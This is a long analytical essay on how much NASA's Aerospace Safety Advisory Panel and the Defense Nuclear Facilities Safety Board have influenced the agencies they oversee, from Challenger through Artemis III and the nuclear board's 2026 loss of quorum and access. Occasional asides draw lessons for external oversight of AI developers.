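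NASA sometimes rejected the panel's advice but gave technical reasons, which is all an adviser can reasonably ask for. The panel suggested letting the nose wheel turn by 15 to 20 degrees, up from 9, to help the orbiter land in strong crosswinds. NASA ran simulations and found that 9 degrees was enough in winds of up to 20 knots, even with a blown tire. On automatic landings, NASA reported that its training aircraft had not touched down consistently or acceptably in automatic mode.

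The January 1986 report also had eight items left open from the year before. By early 1987 the panel had closed only two of them, the filament-wound booster and the Centaur, a rocket stage that the shuttle was to carry in its payload bay. NASA had canceled both projects, which removed the dangers, but this does not show that NASA acted because of the panel.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's criteria for closing items were already loose in January 1985, when it explained that it closed most items after NASA gave an adequate explanation, did the work or planned to do it. The number of closed findings therefore shows how often NASA's answers satisfied the panel. Measuring how often NASA heeded the panel would require checking what NASA changed and whether it would have made those changes anyway.

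### The Rogers Commission and NASA's safety offices

The Rogers Commission thought NASA's own safety staff lacked independence. It recommended a headquarters office whose head would report to the Administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programs. It also wanted a safety panel devoted to the shuttle. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* says the agency planned to create this panel by September 1986, give it direct access to the shuttle program manager, and work out how it would relate to the existing advisory panel.

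Administrator James Fletcher told the President that NASA agreed with the commission and was "vigorously implementing" its recommendations. NASA did create the headquarters office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of the office did not have direct authority, and that safety work across the agency still depended on other programs and centers for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, found that safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It suggested central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost.

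So NASA could accept a recommendation, open a new office and still leave out the part that would have taken some control from its program managers. A presidential commission with national attention did not get everything it asked for, and an ordinary advisory panel had little reason to expect better.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticized NASA's safety organization much more sharply after Challenger. In February 1987 it identified three basic weaknesses. Headquarters lacked the authority to set safety engineering policy for the whole agency. Safety staff did not control the programs that tested and certified hardware. NASA had deliberately avoided calculating the probability of particular failures, so it had no numerical basis for deciding what margin was acceptable. The panel's January 1986 findings on the shuttle dealt with equipment, workload and logistics, and did not include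 these criticisms.

The same report warned against too much oversight. Several committees were by then examining the shuttle, and the members feared that relying on them too heavily would destroy NASA's initiative and self-confidence. Their concern was reasonable, since engineers who expect someone else to catch their mistakes may become less careful. But the commission had just described managers who were far too confident about a joint that their own engineers distrusted.

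### Budget cuts and the alarm of 2001

In the 1990s NASA tried to run the shuttle with less money and fewer people. A 1996 contract gave a single company, United Space Alliance, most shuttle operations and much of the responsibility for safety. NASA eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points and lost many of its own safety specialists. The panel reviewed the effort in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described this as a passing grade that "proved temporary".

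In the mid-1990s the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel complained that NASA did not seem to take software safety seriously, and asked headquarters to examine how thoroughly each center checked its programs. While NASA was working out joint safety rules with Russia, the panel also reported that it had struggled to get the timely, detailed information it needed to feel comfortable in its oversight role. It had no legal right to the documents, so it could only report the problem and promise to keep following the subject.

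In 1999, after several close calls, NASA chartered the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, a temporary group with one task. It concluded that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk, that cost-cutting was eroding its ability to manage risk, and that its safety organization was not independent enough. The team was much more critical of the program than the permanent panel had been three years earlier. Part of the difference may be timing, since the effects of the 1996 contract took a few years to appear.

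By 2001 the panel was alarmed. NASA had expected to replace the shuttle fairly soon, so it had little reason to pay for improvements that would take years to install. As the replacement became a more distant prospect, managers had an aging fleet and a budget based on retiring it soon. At a hearing that September, printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Shuttle Safety* (2004), Senator Bill Nelson complained that NASA planned to cancel or defer all but one of the shuttle's pending safety upgrades. One of the upgrades to be canceled or deferred was a new electric power unit that NASA had earlier ranked among its highest safety priorities. Senator Ron Wyden quoted the panel's chair, Richard Blomberg, who did not think anyone would deliberately fly an unsafe shuttle but worried that "you can get fairly close to the line without knowing it".

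In its annual report for 2001, published in early 2002, the panel judged that current and planned budgets were too small even to keep the risk of flying the shuttle at its existing level. In April 2002, Blomberg, who left the panel that year, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety in all his years of involvement. He feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had worn too thin, though he was not predicting an accident on the next flight or the one after it. Columbia's final mission was the fourth shuttle launch after his testimony.

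NASA responded to the 2001 report by deciding to keep the shuttle flying for longer and setting up a Service Life Extension Program to plan for the extra years, which followed the panel's recommendation, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003). This is one of the better examples in the panel's history of NASA heeding its advice, since the agency changed its planning within a year. The longer plan made it reasonable to invest in upgrades, but it did not provide the money or undo the years of deferral.

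The 2002 report is very different in tone from Blomberg's testimony. The panel's members wrote that safety had remained NASA's first objective and that the agency had made excellent progress on their concerns. They wished "to emphasize that NASA is safe". On the same page, though, they expressed concern that safety offices no longer had independent lines of reporting and funding. They also found that NASA employees did not see a safety job as a good career move, and recommended requiring managers of major projects to work in safety first.

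### Columbia and the resignations

The panel finished that report before Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, and then added only a notice of mourning. At launch two weeks earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During the return to Earth, hot gas entered through the wing's damaged leading edge and destroyed it from inside.

Foam had hit orbiters many times before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people throughout NASA had come to tolerate it without a sufficient engineering reason. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of tolerance normalization of deviance. During the flight, a team of engineers examined the strike but had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board gave this as its main explanation for the poor communication about the debris. An advisory panel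 that met periodically and reported once a year could not intervene in a 16-day flight.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could have raised the foam problem in the preceding years, but in January 1985 it planned to keep assessing the external tank "only if significant modifications are made to it". The panel was following the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles at the time, but its stated concerns included waterproofing and general performance, not impacts from tank debris. It later returned to the tank, though apparently only briefly, giving it less than a page in the annual report after the March 1993 edition.

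Foam is also missing from the safety overview and the "pivotal issues" at the front of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2002 report, which discuss several unexpected problems from that year, including cracks in the orbiters' fuel lines, leaks on the launch pad, and the failure of some explosive-release circuits during an October launch. On that flight, a chunk of foam broke off the tank and dented a ring that joined the tank to one of the boosters. The panel reasoned that NASA had found several of the year's problems late because its tests and inspections did not look for them, and it asked NASA to revise the requirements. This was sensible advice, but it would not necessarily have caught the foam problem, because NASA's engineers had seen foam damage repeatedly and had wrongly decided it was harmless.

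In its history of safety at NASA, the accident board credited the important warnings of 1990, 1999 and 2002 to other reviewers, and mentioned the panel only for its founding and its reassuring verdict of 1996. It called the panel "technically" independent, noting that up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees, though few recent members had been, and that its support staff generally worked for NASA full-time. The board also wanted NASA to have an independent safety function that could halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight, powers the panel did not have. This would be a step toward what engineers call technical authority.

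Members of Congress faulted the panel as well. In September 2003, all nine of its members and two consultants resigned. Departing members responded to the criticism by saying their reports had raised issues that the investigators later confirmed.

The panel's defenders were largely right about NASA's organization. The panel had described the shortage of money, the aging equipment, and the safety offices' lack of independent funding before the accident board did. NASA heeded only some of these warnings, and blaming an advisory panel for decisions it could not make would be unfair. The defense is much weaker on the foam. An Administrator who had acted on every recommendation in the opening chapters of the 2002 report would have had better-funded safety offices and stricter inspections, but no particular reason to stop the next launch.

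## The safety panel since 2003

In November 2003, two months after the old members resigned, NASA appointed a new Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel under a new charter. The new panel had the same purpose at the same agency, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison, although the loss of Columbia had also changed NASA. If the old panel had failed because of who sat on it or how it reported, the new one should have done better.

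NASA has since made some large changes that the panel wanted, even though no fatal accident forced it to. But it usually had other reasons to make them, or other advisers asking for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the panel mattered.

### A new charter and a second audience

The new members came from airlines, industry, universities, the military and the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA (2003) stressed that none of them had worked for the agency or its contractors. One, the retired admiral Walter Cantrell, had sat on the old panel. Four had worked on the Columbia investigation or on the task group checking NASA's response to it.

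The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2004* (2004) includes the panel's charter, which called for a report every quarter and immediate notice of urgent findings. Members served for two years, and the Administrator could reappoint them for up to six, so an Administrator could remove a critic by letting their term expire. The panel was supposed to review NASA's safety systems, but the agency's own safety office supplied its staff and its budget of about $555,000 a year.

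At the panel's first public meeting, in January 2004, its chair, Joseph Dyer, said Administrator Sean O'Keefe had promised it access to information: "What you need, you get." Dyer thought the members' integrity and reputations were the strongest basis for the panel's autonomy. These protections are real, but they depend on the Administrator continuing to choose people with those qualities. The members also doubted that eight people meeting quarterly could follow up the accident board's recommendations, a job they were likely to inherit.

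Section 106 of the NASA Authorization Act of 2005 then required the panel to advise Congress as well as the Administrator and to send both an annual report (U.S. Congress, *109th Congress Public Law 155*). The act also added NASA's management and culture to the subjects the panel must cover.

The panel has a secure way to report outside NASA's management, but it still depends on NASA for its money. According to NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the current budget is about $700,000, which is less than the 2003 budget after adjusting for inflation. Members now serve for six years, and the Administrator picks the NASA employee who calls the meetings and approves the agendas.

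### What the task group saw in 2005

The new panel's first impressions were good. In February 2004 Dyer wrote to O'Keefe that NASA's commitment to safety was "very obvious to us". Eighteen months later, seven people who had watched NASA prepare the shuttle to fly again were much more critical.

The Return to Flight Task Group consisted of 26 outside experts, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey. The group had to judge whether NASA had carried out the 15 recommendations that the accident board wanted finished before the next launch. It concluded that NASA had not fully carried out the three most critical, which were to stop foam coming off the tank, toughen the heat shield, and develop ways to repair it. The group's remit was narrow, and none of its members suggested that NASA ground the shuttle Discovery.

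The seven added their own observations in an annex to the final report. According to Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, they described a design review at which a senior manager remarked that parts did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody objected. When the task group asked for data, it often got slides with no engineering documents behind them. The external tank project listed its certification gaps in a "Verification Limitations Document", which meant it didn't need to request waivers. Managers had also skipped technical work because it would not fit the launch schedule, but the shuttle then stayed grounded for two years.

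Stafford and Covey replied that these were personal views, and that some members with more experience of running large organizations had reached different conclusions. Covey thought the process was no messier than one should expect. But he would not discuss the specific incidents, which are the strongest part of the annex and suggest that some habits the accident board had criticized were still common two years later. Encouragingly, the new Administrator, Michael Griffin, had personally asked for the observations to go into the report.

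One of the seven, Rosemary O'Leary, had joined the safety panel in 2003. Another, the former astronaut Susan Helms, later became its chair.

### Advice that took years

In 2021 the panel recommended that NASA put a single office in charge of its lunar missions, an arrangement it had once sought for the shuttle. NASA set up the office in 2023, but Congress had also ordered one by then, so the panel can claim only part of the credit.

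The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel worried for more than a decade about how NASA would bring down the International Space Station safely. It recommended a funded plan in 2022, and in June 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for the job. The panel said in its report for 2024 that it intended to close the recommendation, but it had "grave concerns" that the cost, more than $1 billion, would come out of the station's operating budget.

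The panel's advice about the station's spacesuits has produced less progress. The suits date from the early shuttle flights, and in 2019 the panel urged NASA to begin replacing them immediately. NASA found a contractor, but the company withdrew, and in January 2025 the panel reported that no new suit was in development for the station.

NASA gave one difficult engineering question to a separate review team instead of the panel. The Orion capsule's heat shield had lost chunks of charred material when it returned from an uncrewed test flight in December 2022. The review team's chair also belonged to the panel but was acting independently of it. In December 2024, before the panel had reviewed the engineering behind the decision, NASA announced that astronauts would fly with the existing shield but return on a different path. The crew flew around the Moon and came home safely in April 2026, but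 the panel could not have caught a mistake in the analysis before NASA made its choice.

### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station. Before the capsule's first flight with a crew, the panel asked NASA's leaders whether decisions about risk might drift to Boeing, whose interests could differ from NASA's. The leaders assured the panel that everyone understood who was responsible for what.

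Starliner launched in June 2024 with Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams aboard, for a mission of at least eight days. As it approached the station, helium leaked and several thrusters overheated. The astronauts flew the capsule by hand until four of five failed thrusters started working again, and then docked. After about two months of tests, NASA still could not estimate the risk of more failures on the way home. It sent Starliner back empty and gave the astronauts seats on a SpaceX Dragon. Another thruster, this one in the crew module, failed on the empty capsule.

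The panel's members attended NASA's readiness reviews as observers and asked questions in separate meetings. Early on, they wondered whether NASA would seriously consider using Dragon, and it did. They did not claim that their questions were the reason. NASA could consider Dragon because it had paid two competing companies to build capsules. A single AI project that found a serious fault in its only frontier model might have nothing to switch to.

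In its report for 2024, the panel cited the episode as an example of a strong safety culture, but also found that NASA and Boeing had been unclear about who had authority over key decisions. It could not work out how someone had waived a requirement on how many thruster failures the crew module must tolerate, apparently without the test data to justify it. The panel had asked the right question before launch, but the answer it received was wrong, and it had no power to make NASA prove that answer.

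NASA itself later judged the flight much more harshly. By February 2026 it had classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had "owned our mistakes". The panel had recommended in December 2025 that NASA rethink how it handles such incidents, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. That recommendation may have contributed to the change, but a NASA investigation was already under way by January 2025.

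The two verdicts are compatible if NASA made a good decision in orbit after making bad ones before launch. Still, the panel's warm praise is striking because its chair, Helms, had signed the 2005 annex. NASA may have improved a great deal in twenty years, or the panel may have given too much weight to the good outcome.

### The 2025 report

The panel released its next annual report on February 25, 2026. Many of its concerns were about whether NASA still had the people and authority to supervise its contractors. Budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The agency was also buying more spaceflight as a service, which makes it less clear who is responsible for safety.

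These problems make each other worse, because NASA needs its own experienced engineers to question a design that a company owns, and it was losing those engineers. The panel also listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. Under this arrangement, engineers outside a program's management own its technical requirements and must approve any waiver. The Starliner waiver shows why this arrangement matters.

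According to NASA, the panel recommended that the agency change how it decides what to build and what to buy, re-examine the planned Moon landing and later missions, and declare mishaps promptly. Isaacman accepted the criticism and said NASA was "already on the path to implementing change". He promised to reconsider when NASA should build, buy or rent its spacecraft, and to turn some contractor jobs into civil service posts. He had announced a workforce plan earlier that month. These were mostly promises, and nobody could yet tell whether NASA would regain the expertise it had lost.

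### Artemis III

Artemis is NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. Artemis III was to make the first crewed landing since 1972, using a version of SpaceX's Starship as the lander. In its 2023 report the panel objected that the mission would attempt too many things for the first time. A year later it called the mission "oversubscribed" and suggested spreading the new steps over several flights, as NASA had done with Apollo.

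The panel was blunter in its 2025 report, which rated Artemis III a high risk and criticized its "stacking of firsts", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. These included a new lander, Starship, that had to refuel in space, new spacesuits, and a landing near the lunar south pole. The panel thought Starship would probably not be ready within the next few years. It also doubted that a vehicle six times as tall as it was wide could land safely on rough, badly lit ground.

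Two days later, Isaacman changed the mission. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where the crew will practice docking in 2027 with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. The first landing moves to Artemis IV in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*, the new plan appeared to address many of the panel's core concerns.

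Isaacman did not credit the panel. He agreed with every point it had raised, but called them "pretty obvious observations" and said, "I can't say we actually collaborated on it." The timing partly supports him. NASA had been discussing the plan with its contractors for several weeks, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026), so the report cannot have caused a decision that NASA had largely made before its release. The decision could still have resulted from the panel's earlier warnings, because the panel had been making the same argument since its 2023 report and had repeated it in public that December.

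Others had said similar things. The NASA Advisory Council, a separate group, had recommended for years that the agency launch its Moon rocket at least once a year. Wayne Hale, who chaired the council's human spaceflight committee for a decade, said the lack of a test flight for the lander had always troubled him. The Space Review pointed out that neither lander could have been ready to carry a crew to the Moon in 2027, so a flight that year had to do something else. NASA also had a new Administrator and $4.1 billion in new money from Congress for two more rockets.

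The panel can fairly claim to have identified the problem about two years before NASA acted and to have kept it in front of Congress. When Isaacman announced the change, senior members of the House committee that oversees NASA judged it partly by the panel's advice. Zoe Lofgren thought the plan appeared consistent with that advice, while Brian Babin wanted to know how NASA would deal with the panel's recurring findings. This is probably the clearest benefit of the 2005 law. But nobody can show that NASA would have kept the old plan if the panel had said nothing. A warning that only the panel gave and that NASA followed reluctantly would be better evidence of the panel's influence, but Artemis III was not such a case.

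The problem was also easy to see. Anyone with the mission plan could count the firsts, whereas finding a weak booster joint or a faulty thruster takes test data and engineers who know the hardware. Rival AI labs find this harder kind of problem in each other's models, and the panel's success with Artemis III provides little evidence about whether a similar overseer could do the same.

In October 2026 the panel praised Isaacman for changing Artemis III and said it would soon ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Many of the firsts planned for Artemis III had moved to Artemis IV. NASA requires the lander to land once without a crew and then restart its engine before that mission, but not to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former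 astronaut, said the panel had been told that fueling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that it would take six to eight.

NASA could follow the panel's advice on Artemis III and still aim to land in 2028. Following it on Artemis IV might mean giving up that date, and Isaacman is determined to land astronauts before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

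## The nuclear safety board and the loss of access

NASA's safety panel can only advise, so its record doesn't show whether stronger legal rights would have helped. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has those rights, but by July 2026 the Department of Energy was withholding the kinds of reports it had sent the board's staff for years.

The President left the board's seats empty, and department officials adopted a narrower reading of the law, though nobody repealed the board's powers. The board still inspects plants and publishes its findings, but the department has halted one safety review and settled other questions before the board could comment.

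### From an inspector's note to a formal recommendation

The board's own staff at the sites are the first to raise most of its concerns. Resident inspectors at five of the ten sites (Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge) watch daily operations and report to the board every week. Engineers who cover the other five sites report every month. According to GAO, the board publishes all of these reports on its website. The staff also request documents, and the Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that it had answered 181 such requests in fiscal 2025.

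If a concern persists, the board writes to the Secretary. Some letters only pass on observations, while others carry a reporting requirement, which obliges the department to supply a report, a briefing or both by a given date. The Secretary must respond but can disagree with the board. In fiscal 2024 the board sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, and half of them included a reporting requirement.

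The board's concern about old mine hoists went through most of these stages. The hoists serve the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste deep under New Mexico, and workers would need them to escape in an emergency. The board's staff raised the hoists' age in several monthly reports during fiscal 2024 and again in conversation the next year. In June 2025 the board asked the Secretary for a plan to reduce the risk. Officials briefed the board that September and agreed that the hoists might be unreliable, but did not agree that this made them unsafe. A contractor finished repairing one of the shafts the same month. The board deserves only some of the credit, because the department said the repair was for reliability and the work may well have been under way before the June letter.

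A formal recommendation is the last step. The Secretary's written acceptance or rejection starts another set of deadlines. After accepting, the Secretary has 90 days to send the board an implementation plan, or 135 with an extension, and then a year to carry out the plan. If the work takes longer, as the department says it usually does, the department must explain the delay to Congress.

### What became of the recommendations

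The board issued four recommendations between 2019 and 2024. The department accepted three and rejected one, so AllGov, a reference website about federal agencies, is out of date in stating that the department has never formally rejected a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Subject | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accident scenarios at Pantex without adequate controls | Accepted | Board closed it in January 2025 |
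| 2019-2 | Safety of the tritium plants at Savannah River | Rejected | Board asked for yearly progress reports; department missed the one due in April 2026 |
| 2020-1 | Gaps in the department's nuclear safety rules | Accepted | 11 of 17 milestones done by October 2024; main items overdue |
| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material around Los Alamos | Accepted | Plan issued in October 2024; part of it on hold |

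The first of these concerned Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble nuclear weapons and take them apart. In February 2019 the board warned the Secretary that the plant had not adequately guarded against some possible accidents. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that builds and maintains warheads, reported in January 2024 that it had completed every action in its plan. The board then asked whether the actions had worked and received a briefing on the answer in December 2024. It closed the recommendation the following month, almost six years after issuing it. On the same day, it asked for a report on unresolved safety issues in the hazard analysis for the B61 bomb.

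This was much stricter than the practice of NASA's safety panel in the 1980s, which closed findings when NASA had only planned the work. But the department's account of the recommendation consists of notices, briefings and letters, and does not identify a machine or building that changed.

The better-documented physical changes followed ordinary letters. For example, the designers of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before they received any radiation. According to GAO, the board objected in fiscal 2024 that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and demanded a report. During fiscal 2025 the weapons agency upgraded the design of the sealed boxes in which workers handle plutonium, added local alarms, improved the fire suppression system and adopted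 a stronger container for plutonium oxide. The board commended the changes in May 2025. The agency may have planned some of them anyway, but this is a fairly clear case of a program heeding a warning while the plant was still being designed and only the drawings had to change.

A 2021 letter from the board had a slower effect at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The board was worried that uranium left in disused equipment in one building could cause an accidental chain reaction. Y-12 has been permanently isolating the equipment ever since, including five more systems in fiscal 2025.

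Even the rejected recommendation seems to have had some effect. The board had warned that a serious accident at the plants handling tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, could give large radiation doses to people working nearby. One such accident would be a fire started by an earthquake. After the Secretary refused, the board used its lesser power to require a yearly report on safety upgrades, as Lee (2026), its one remaining member, explained to Congress in July. In October 2024 the plants adopted a new safety analysis that required additional protections for fires, heavy lifts and vehicle crashes. In April 2026, the department official Sosson still listed the rejected recommendation among the department's continuing nuclear safety priorities.

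The Secretary accepted Recommendation 2020-1 in 2021, but the department has not yet issued the recommendation's most important product, a new order on how plants must write and maintain the analyses that govern their safe operation. Experts from industry, the department and the board drafted the order together, and the department was supposed to issue it by December 2024. Lee (2026), a January report to Congress, says that the department told the board in May 2025 that it could not give a date. The department has paused work on its safety orders and standards while it responds to presidential executive orders.

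So the Secretary's formal answer was a poor guide to what the department then did. It acted more on some of the board's letters, and arguably on a recommendation it had rejected, than on one it had promised to carry out.

### The order of 2018

The board was in a weak position when its first serious fight over access began. The two outside assessments of 2018 found that its members' quarrels had spread to the rest of the agency. Members and staff had lost confidence in each other. Morale was very low, and people who dealt with the board questioned whether it could still do its job.

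In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the plants, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. At a public hearing in August, the board's staff testified that they had been struggling since May to get information, including documents about a worker's complaint and about safety problems at the plutonium plant in Los Alamos (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

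The following spring, board member Joyce Connery said that staff at one site had been shut out of certain meetings twice in a row, which she called a "140 roadblock" (Leone 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*; DNFSB is the board).

Congress took the board's side in the defense act for fiscal 2020, which lets the Secretary refuse access only to people who lack the right security clearance or do not need the information for their job. Congress also forbade the board to publish "deliberative process information", meaning the drafts and internal advice that officials produce while making a decision. That ban suggests the board has a right to see such material.

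The department replaced its order in June 2020, but the two agencies disagreed about what the new one meant. That October, GAO found that they had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles. A House committee told them to put an agreement in writing, and in February 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding covering access to buildings, people and information. The department did not refuse the board anything in the first half of that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022).

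Congress restored the board's access, but the whole process took almost four years. Nuclear plants change slowly enough that a board can catch up on what it missed, but an AI developer might train and replace several generations of models in four years.

By September 2025 the board had also fully carried out 36 of the 41 recommendations that GAO, the inspector general and the National Academy of Public Administration had made for running it better. It had appointed an executive director of operations, started to discuss decisions in person instead of relying so much on written votes, and begun to publish members' comments when they did vote in writing. GAO credited these changes with improving morale and relations with outsiders. One of the five remaining recommendations was to refresh the board's membership, which the board can't do itself.

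The department refused the board more than ever in 2026, even though the board was better run than it had been in 2018. This suggests that the board's own failings did not cause the trouble in 2018.

### One member left

The 2020 law that protected the board's access also made it harder to keep the board's seats filled. Previously, a member whose term had ended could stay on until a successor arrived. Congress ended this in most cases, so a President can now shrink the board by not nominating anyone.

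By August 2025 the board had two members, one short of a quorum. Its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, completed his second term on October 18. That left Patricia Lee as the only member. The Senate confirmed her in July 2024, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). If nobody joins her before then, the board may have no members.

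The board prepared for this by sending the Secretary a letter on October 17, the day before Summers's term ended, setting out which powers it could still use. The same day it sent the results of a formal investigation at Pantex, which it had opened after workers complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while people work on them. The investigators had found 19 ways to improve safety. In November the trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported that the board intended to continue its work (*DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025)).

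With one member, the board cannot vote to issue a formal recommendation. Most of its other work continues, because it had already delegated some of the chair's authority and some of its own functions to the staff. Inspectors still visit the plants and file reports, and Lee writes to the Secretary and to Congress and sets deadlines for replies.

But those letters are of little use unless the department answers them. Some career officials argued that they could leave certain requests unanswered because the board had no quorum. In an April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Lee (2026) replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has. The department completed its responses to 13 reporting requirements in fiscal 2025. In the first half of 2026 it responded to three, and it missed the deadline for answering the Pantex investigation.

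President Biden had nominated William White, a senior adviser in the department's own cleanup office, to a seat in 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *William White Receives Nomination to Serve on Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*), but White never joined the board. In June 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, complained in a letter that President Trump had left positions empty at agencies meant to have bipartisan leadership, including the board (Schumer, 2026). In mid-November the Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* listed no nominee for the board.

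### The department's case

The department first resisted the board by delaying. At its Nevada site, the department is expanding an underground laboratory for subcritical experiments, in which scientists test plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Leaders of the weapons agency were considering whether to exempt the laboratory from fire suppression and safe evacuation requirements, although the agency's own experts had found no technical justification for an exemption. For five months in 2025, the board's staff tried unsuccessfully to discuss the exemption, and during that time the leaders conditionally approved it. In January 2026, Lee accurately reported to Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied the board anything.

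On March 10, 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of the weapons agency and Greg Sosson of the cleanup office, gave managers at the department's sites a general rule for such cases in a memorandum of "clarifying instructions". The memorandum, which Lee attached to the April letter, is the fullest statement of the department's side.

McConnell and Sosson start from the board's role as an adviser to the Secretary, who owns the plants, answers for their safety and makes the decisions. Site managers had complained that the board's staff sometimes asked for things outside their authority, so the memorandum sets out limits on the board's access and authority. The board has no authority over buildings that are not defense nuclear facilities. It may evaluate current safety rules, but officials are not to show it drafts or internal deliberations, because disclosure would intrude on the privileges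 of the President and the Secretary. Congress also excluded the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. An employee who thinks a request might exceed these limits must refer it to headquarters and provide nothing in the meantime.

Some of this is reasonable. Congress did limit the board to defense nuclear facilities, and the Nevada site is large and has many other buildings. Officials may also be less frank in writing if they expect an outsider to read every draft. But the limits on the board's remit have never been very clear in practice. For example, the statute excludes facilities and activities involved in transporting nuclear material, yet the Secretary accepted a recommendation about moving radioactive material within Los Alamos.

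Lee's reply was mostly about the wording of the law. Congress gave the board access to what "the Board considers necessary", so the department cannot decide what the board needs. Lee defended the board's right to see drafts by pointing to the 2020 amendment and to the department's current order, which acknowledges that right. In their argument about weapons, McConnell and Sosson had left out the next sentence of the statute, which entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The board has never claimed to oversee weapon design, but it has long overseen the assembly and dismantling of weapons at Pantex.

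The board clearly has the stronger argument about drafts and weapons information, since the text supports it. The department has a better case about unrelated buildings. But its remedy is a bad one, because its staff black out whatever they judge irrelevant and the board cannot tell whether they judged correctly.

Cost plays a surprisingly small part in the department's case. Supplying thousands of documents a year must take a lot of staff time, and the department paused a joint workshop on aging buildings while it weighed the costs and benefits. McConnell and Sosson also reminded managers that the board has to consider whether its recommendations are economically feasible. But they did not estimate what the board's reviews cost or give an example of a review that had delayed production.

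The managers of a single AI project could make the argument about drafts even more effectively, because plans for a training run, draft safety tests and proposals to give a model access to new systems are deliberative until somebody approves them. An overseer that saw them only after approval would lose its main advantage over a rival lab, the ability to object before the model exists.

### Eight refusals and a halted review

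Lee gave the Secretary until May 30 to respond to the April letter but received no response. In the July report to Congress, Lee listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused since January.

| What the board wanted | The department's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to the weapons agency's regular safety call with its sites | For agency staff and contractors only; sent the written slides |
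| Nevada managers' reports on safety and operations | Stopped sending them, then sent them with parts blacked out |
| Nevada's schedule of work on safety analyses | Stopped sending it, then sent it with parts blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | Contained deliberative information |
| To observe meetings on which buildings and equipment to upgrade | Decisions not yet made, and mostly about other kinds of facility |
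| The technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | For internal purposes only |
| To observe meetings planning subcritical experiments | Board not invited, after an internal review |
| The schedule of those experiments | Went beyond the board's mission |

Most of these were routine documents and meetings. The board's staff had been reading or attending many of them for years, and had observed the meetings on upgrades for a decade. This kind of access rarely produces a dramatic finding, but it helps reviewers decide where to look. The Pantex exemptions are different because the department had permanently excused two projects from basic nuclear safety requirements and then refused to show the board its technical reasons.

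The trend began with two refusals in January, before the March memorandum gave site managers a justification that they then quoted. The board's engineers met the site's lawyer to discuss the change, then described it in their monthly report, DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The board could at least still tell the public that it was being denied access.

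The count of eight is also too low. Lee listed nine more staff requests that the department had neither granted nor refused, though later events had made two of them moot. One of the nine was for a review of electrical testers at Pantex.

Workers there use the testers on nuclear weapons while assembling, dismantling and refurbishing them. A tester that sent stray electricity into a weapon could be very dangerous. The testers also check that some of the weapon's safety components work, so a faulty tester might pass a bad component. For both reasons, the plant's own safety analysis relies on the testers.

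The board's staff planned a review and asked for 33 documents: 4 from the weapons agency's headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia National Laboratories. That is about 1 percent of what the department supplies in a normal year. The agency cooperated at first, and the staff met people at Pantex on January 28 and 29 and people from Sandia on February 10. On March 11, a day after the memorandum's date, the agency paused its support, including the documents, while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later it still had not answered, and Lee told Congress that the board had been unable to do the review.

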